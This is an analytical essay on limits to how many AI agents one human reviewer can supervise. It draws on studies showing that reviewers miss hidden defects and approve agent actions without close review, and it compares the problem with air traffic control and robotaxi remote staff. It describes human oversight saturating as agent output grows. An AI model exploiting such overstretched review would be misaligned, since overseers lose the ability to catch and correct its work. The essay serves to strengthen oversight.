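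No public authority appears to limit how many AI agents one person may review in office or software work. Microsoft proposed a "human-agent ratio" in April 2025, but Augment Code, a company that sells coding agents, points out that it came without a formula. *Span of control = how many agents you can effectively supervise*, guidance from the software consultancy VirtusLab, suggests three to seven agents per developer, by analogy with the number of staff one manager can supervise.

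The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on the share of their research that AI agents do and how often people step in. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), neither has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger a limit. In practice, developers often start as many agents as they choose.

### How many agents people handle and what they miss

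Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight of the developers usually ran three agents. The most each developer had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described giving small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

The researchers then gave 16 developers two sets of short programming tasks, one with their usual kind of tools and one with a new tool for planning and monitoring agents. With the new tool, the average peak rose from 2.3 agents to 3.25, and participants finished 63 per cent more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control, or better at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. They didn't have to review the code, so the experiment measured how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be more than they can check.

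Other experiments have tested how well people check agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose code sometimes contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but often not the ones that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small errors with large effects when they read an agent's record of its steps. With a better display, they found errors faster and were more confident, but they were no more accurate.

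Many developers also say that they approve agents' actions without looking closely. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about seven types of action for which an agent may need permission, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. Of these users, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully read most or all of the code, so care with the code didn't reliably extend to the actions. Of all respondents, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents.

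Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey doesn't relate those habits to the number of agents.

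A survey of 1,488 American workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside comes a little closer. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of AI users had experienced this kind of mental fatigue, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Those affected made 39 per cent more major errors, according to UNLEASH (2026), a human resources news site. But overworked people may use more agents and make more mistakes, so the survey can't show that the agents caused the errors.

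None of these researchers gave the same people two, four and eight agents and counted the errors they missed each time. That experiment would be the nearest equivalent of a CAPAN study, and without it any limit is a guess. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most work on human oversight of AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

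### When a company asked for twice the output

The best evidence on rising volume comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

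The company reached its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these percentages to a starting volume of 100.

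| Pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a human reviewer's comment | 39 | 65 |
| With human approval but no comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that no human had reviewed therefore grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention, and the company merged the extra work without their review. Automated review filled part of the gap, as its coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

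The obvious signs of harm did not appear. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the old human reviews may have been unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

The picture is less consistent in public code. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organisations and found that, for accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share of changes with a human review fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. For other contributors, reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half, whether or not there were signs of AI use. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that most AI-generated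 pull requests got no review, and *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of merged changes by a person working with AI got no outside review or comment.

On the other hand, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes merged without review had been falling steadily. In the projects that skipped some reviews, 69 per cent of agents' test changes were merged without review, but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes. That looks like a sensible use of reviewers' limited attention. The studies' samples differ too much to show whether review is getting better or worse overall.

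Companies press for more output. beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), which quotes the Harvard Business Review article on the fatigue survey, says that some firms reward employees for how much AI they use, and that Meta counts lines of AI-written code when it assesses engineers. Long and colleagues cite a claim by Cursor, which sells a coding tool, that one engineer with a fleet of agents shortened an 18-month project.

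According to Bodkin and colleagues, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, describes a future stage in which hundreds to thousands of agents run and people watch only for exceptions. A reviewer who spent 42 minutes of each hour checking 1,000 agents would have about two and a half seconds for each. Cherny doesn't suggest checking them all, so the plan replaces the limit on agents per reviewer instead of raising it.

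These examples show pressure to produce more, but only indirect pressure to raise the number of agents per reviewer. Documented cases of a company dismissing reviewers and giving their agents to the remaining staff are hard to find. The company with the doubling target added reviewers, though far fewer than it needed.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are a closer precedent than aircraft because private companies decide how many cars each person supports. In February 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each person on duty.

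The staff respond when a car requests help with an unclear situation, and do not watch 43 cars at once. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, according to the company, they have never driven its taxis remotely on American roads. Their workload depends on how often requests arrive. If each of 43 cars sent one request an hour and each response took a minute, a worker would be busy for 43 minutes of the hour, just over CAPAN's threshold for a controller. With one request per car every ten hours, the work would take about four minutes an hour.

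Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, says all of them refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. It also found no federal standards for this work. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. The case shows why disclosure matters, but the report doesn't say whether the worker was busy at the time.

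Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that China's regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. If this second-hand account is right, a public authority can set such a ratio. According to the same source, the rule partly reflected fears for taxi drivers' jobs, so the number was not purely an estimate of what an operator could handle. A looser ratio may be justified if the cars now need less help.

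### The argument from air traffic control

The argument that air traffic control is a precedent for AI review has four premises:

1. There is a limit to how much one person can supervise, but it is hard to observe.
2. The organisation that sets the number gains from higher throughput.
3. The cost of keeping to the limit is visible at once, while the cost of exceeding it is rare and late.
4. Those who want more throughput have a stronger voice than the supervisor.

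If all four are true, the number should creep upwards until something goes badly wrong.

Controllers clearly have a limit, though experts still disagree about how to calculate it. The best sign that reviewers have one is that the number of reviews with comments stayed at about three a month while the work doubled, although reviewers can also read carefully and approve without commenting. A reviewer's limit is probably harder to observe, because a reviewer who misses a defect usually notices nothing, while a controller who falls behind hears pilots calling and sees aircraft converging.

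The second premise is only partly true of air traffic providers. They earn more when they handle more flights, but most are state-owned and their penalties for delay are capped. A company that uses AI agents benefits directly from each extra approval. It also pays for defects in its own products, which should make it careful if it can trace them to poor review. The company that sells the agents earns more when customers run more of them and often pays little when a customer's review fails.

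The two cases are most alike in timing. Air traffic delays appear in the statistics the same day, while the collision a limit guards against may never happen. Similarly, unreviewed work forms a visible queue, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", its term for agents outrunning their human overseers, can begin unnoticed long before anything fails. However, most software mistakes do far less harm than a collision, and companies find many of them within days. For routine code, exceeding the limit may do so little harm overall that a higher limit is the right choice. The comparison is more convincing where agents can move money, change medical records or control equipment.

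The fourth premise fits AI much better than aviation. Airlines complain loudly, but controllers have unions and scarce licences, and a strike in France can delay flights across Europe. Software reviewers rarely have comparable bargaining power. The reviewer is often the person who started the agents and wants the work finished. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload, so many of the people best placed to object to weak review also benefit from it.

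The larger problem for the argument's conclusion is that there is no documented case of a European provider raising declared capacity to an unsafe level because of a target or an airline's request, though the safety metrics are too coarse to rule it out. Providers mostly missed their targets and let flights wait, whereas the software company met its target within a year and more work passed with little or no human review.

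Air traffic control is therefore an example of a safety limit that largely held under commercial pressure, even though this caused heavy delays. It is a poor example of a limit that gave way, so the case for worrying about reviewers has to rest mainly on evidence about reviewers.

### Differences that matter

Air traffic providers are monopolies, while AI companies already face pressure from competitors. Bodkin and colleagues see a risk that this pressure would lead the companies to weaken their own checks. Competition can also help, but only with defects that customers notice, since they may leave a company whose product keeps breaking.

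No outside body manages the flow of work from AI agents to reviewers the way Europe's Network Manager manages the flow of air traffic. But a company controls both its agents and its reviewers, so it could hold work back without needing an international agency or anyone else's consent.

Waiting is also much safer for an agent than for an aircraft. Finished code can sit in a queue overnight, and engineers can often reverse a bad change, while an aircraft in flight needs a controller until it lands. In principle, this means nobody ever has to overload a reviewer, which is probably the strongest reason for optimism about AI. Developers still see waiting as a loss, though, and one whom Long and colleagues interviewed described a stalled session as "wasting my agent's time". Some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a password, also can't be undone, so permission to act needs a stricter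 limit than review of finished code.

AI can help with the checking, as conflict alerts and datalink help controllers. If it reduces the time needed to check each item carefully from seven minutes to five, a higher limit is justified, but it is less clear whether it does so in practice. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after software projects adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed 10 per cent more pull requests, with about 14 per cent more comments on each. Contributors had responded to the tool by submitting more work.

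Reviewers may also get worse at the job. Controllers practise their skill on every shift, but developers who approve code instead of writing it get less practice at writing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation erodes the abilities that oversight requires. If so, a limit that is safe this year could be too high in three years, even if the agents stay the same.

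Agents are harder to count than aircraft. A company could replace ten agents with one that directs ten helpers, and its ratio of agents to reviewers would look ten times better. A limit on the number of items each reviewer checks, or on minutes of checking, would be harder to evade.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much, and intervene or override it. Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

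Neither article specifies how many systems one person may oversee. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, at least two must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A regulator could still argue that someone watching 50 systems can't oversee any of them effectively. But the law has no equivalent of declared capacity, and it doesn't require anyone to hold work back when there is more than the overseers can handle.

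These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are part of other products, and mentions credit scoring as a high-risk use. Ordinary coding agents generally don't count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not have covered the company that doubled its output.

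### arXiv's limit on papers

In October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month to reduce the demand on its human moderators. The website's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, partly because AI makes papers easier to write, and September's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

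Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only 1 per cent. Over the previous two years, the monthly total had grown by an average of almost 3 per cent a month. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month of data is too little to tell.

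The cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so large groups can take turns submitting, as the scientist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expected. More fundamentally, the cap limits how many papers each person submits, but not how many the moderators receive. If 25,000 people submit two papers each, the moderators get 50,000. An air traffic regulation instead limits how many flights reach the controllers.

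The arXiv case also supports the second premise by contrast. arXiv does not sell papers, and its own staff and volunteers have to handle extra submissions, so it had good reason to limit submissions. A company that profits from each extra item has less reason to set a limit.

### Safeguards that could transfer

Flow control is the aviation safeguard most worth copying. A company could cap the number of items waiting for each reviewer and stop its agents from starting new tasks when the queue reaches that cap. Holding an airliner on the ground costs about 120 euros a minute by the earlier estimate, while pausing most agents costs far less. The cap has to apply to the reviewer's whole queue, or the company will repeat arXiv's problem.

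The limit on agents per reviewer should be based on measurements of reviewers' work and leave some time in reserve. AI companies can run tests that would be impossible with live aircraft. They can mix known mistakes into real work, see how many of them reviewers miss at different workloads, and remove them before they do any harm. Such tests would also show whether an AI assistant has reduced the time a careful check takes.

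A permanent increase in the limit on agents per reviewer should require evidence that each item takes less work to review. Without that rule, managers will be tempted to clear a backlog by raising the limit slightly, since a small rise can remove much of a queue. The company should also keep measuring the load against the old limit, as an auditor would for an air traffic sector, so that a series of small increases stays visible.

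Reviewers need to be able to reduce their own load on a bad day, as a flow desk can lower a sector's monitoring value for the day. They also need to be able to report, without penalty, that they approved work they didn't understand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, which resembles how control centres organise shifts.

Output targets need to be paired with targets for safety or review. The European scheme pays for punctuality but not for safety, and the software company's target counted merged changes regardless of who had read them. He et al. advise companies to set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. A company could meet a coverage target by approving changes without comment, so it would also have to check some of the reviews.

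That check should come from someone whose pay doesn't depend on output. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of research at an AI company and question the people responsible, who have to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that research. Auditors who rely on the company for income could go easy on it, so Bodkin and colleagues favour auditors the company doesn't choose.

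A single legal limit on agents per reviewer would work badly. Europe has no common number of flights per controller because airspace sectors differ too much, and agents' tasks differ even more. Regulators could instead require each company that uses agents for high-risk work to declare its own limit, explain how it measured that limit, and report how often reviewers exceeded it.
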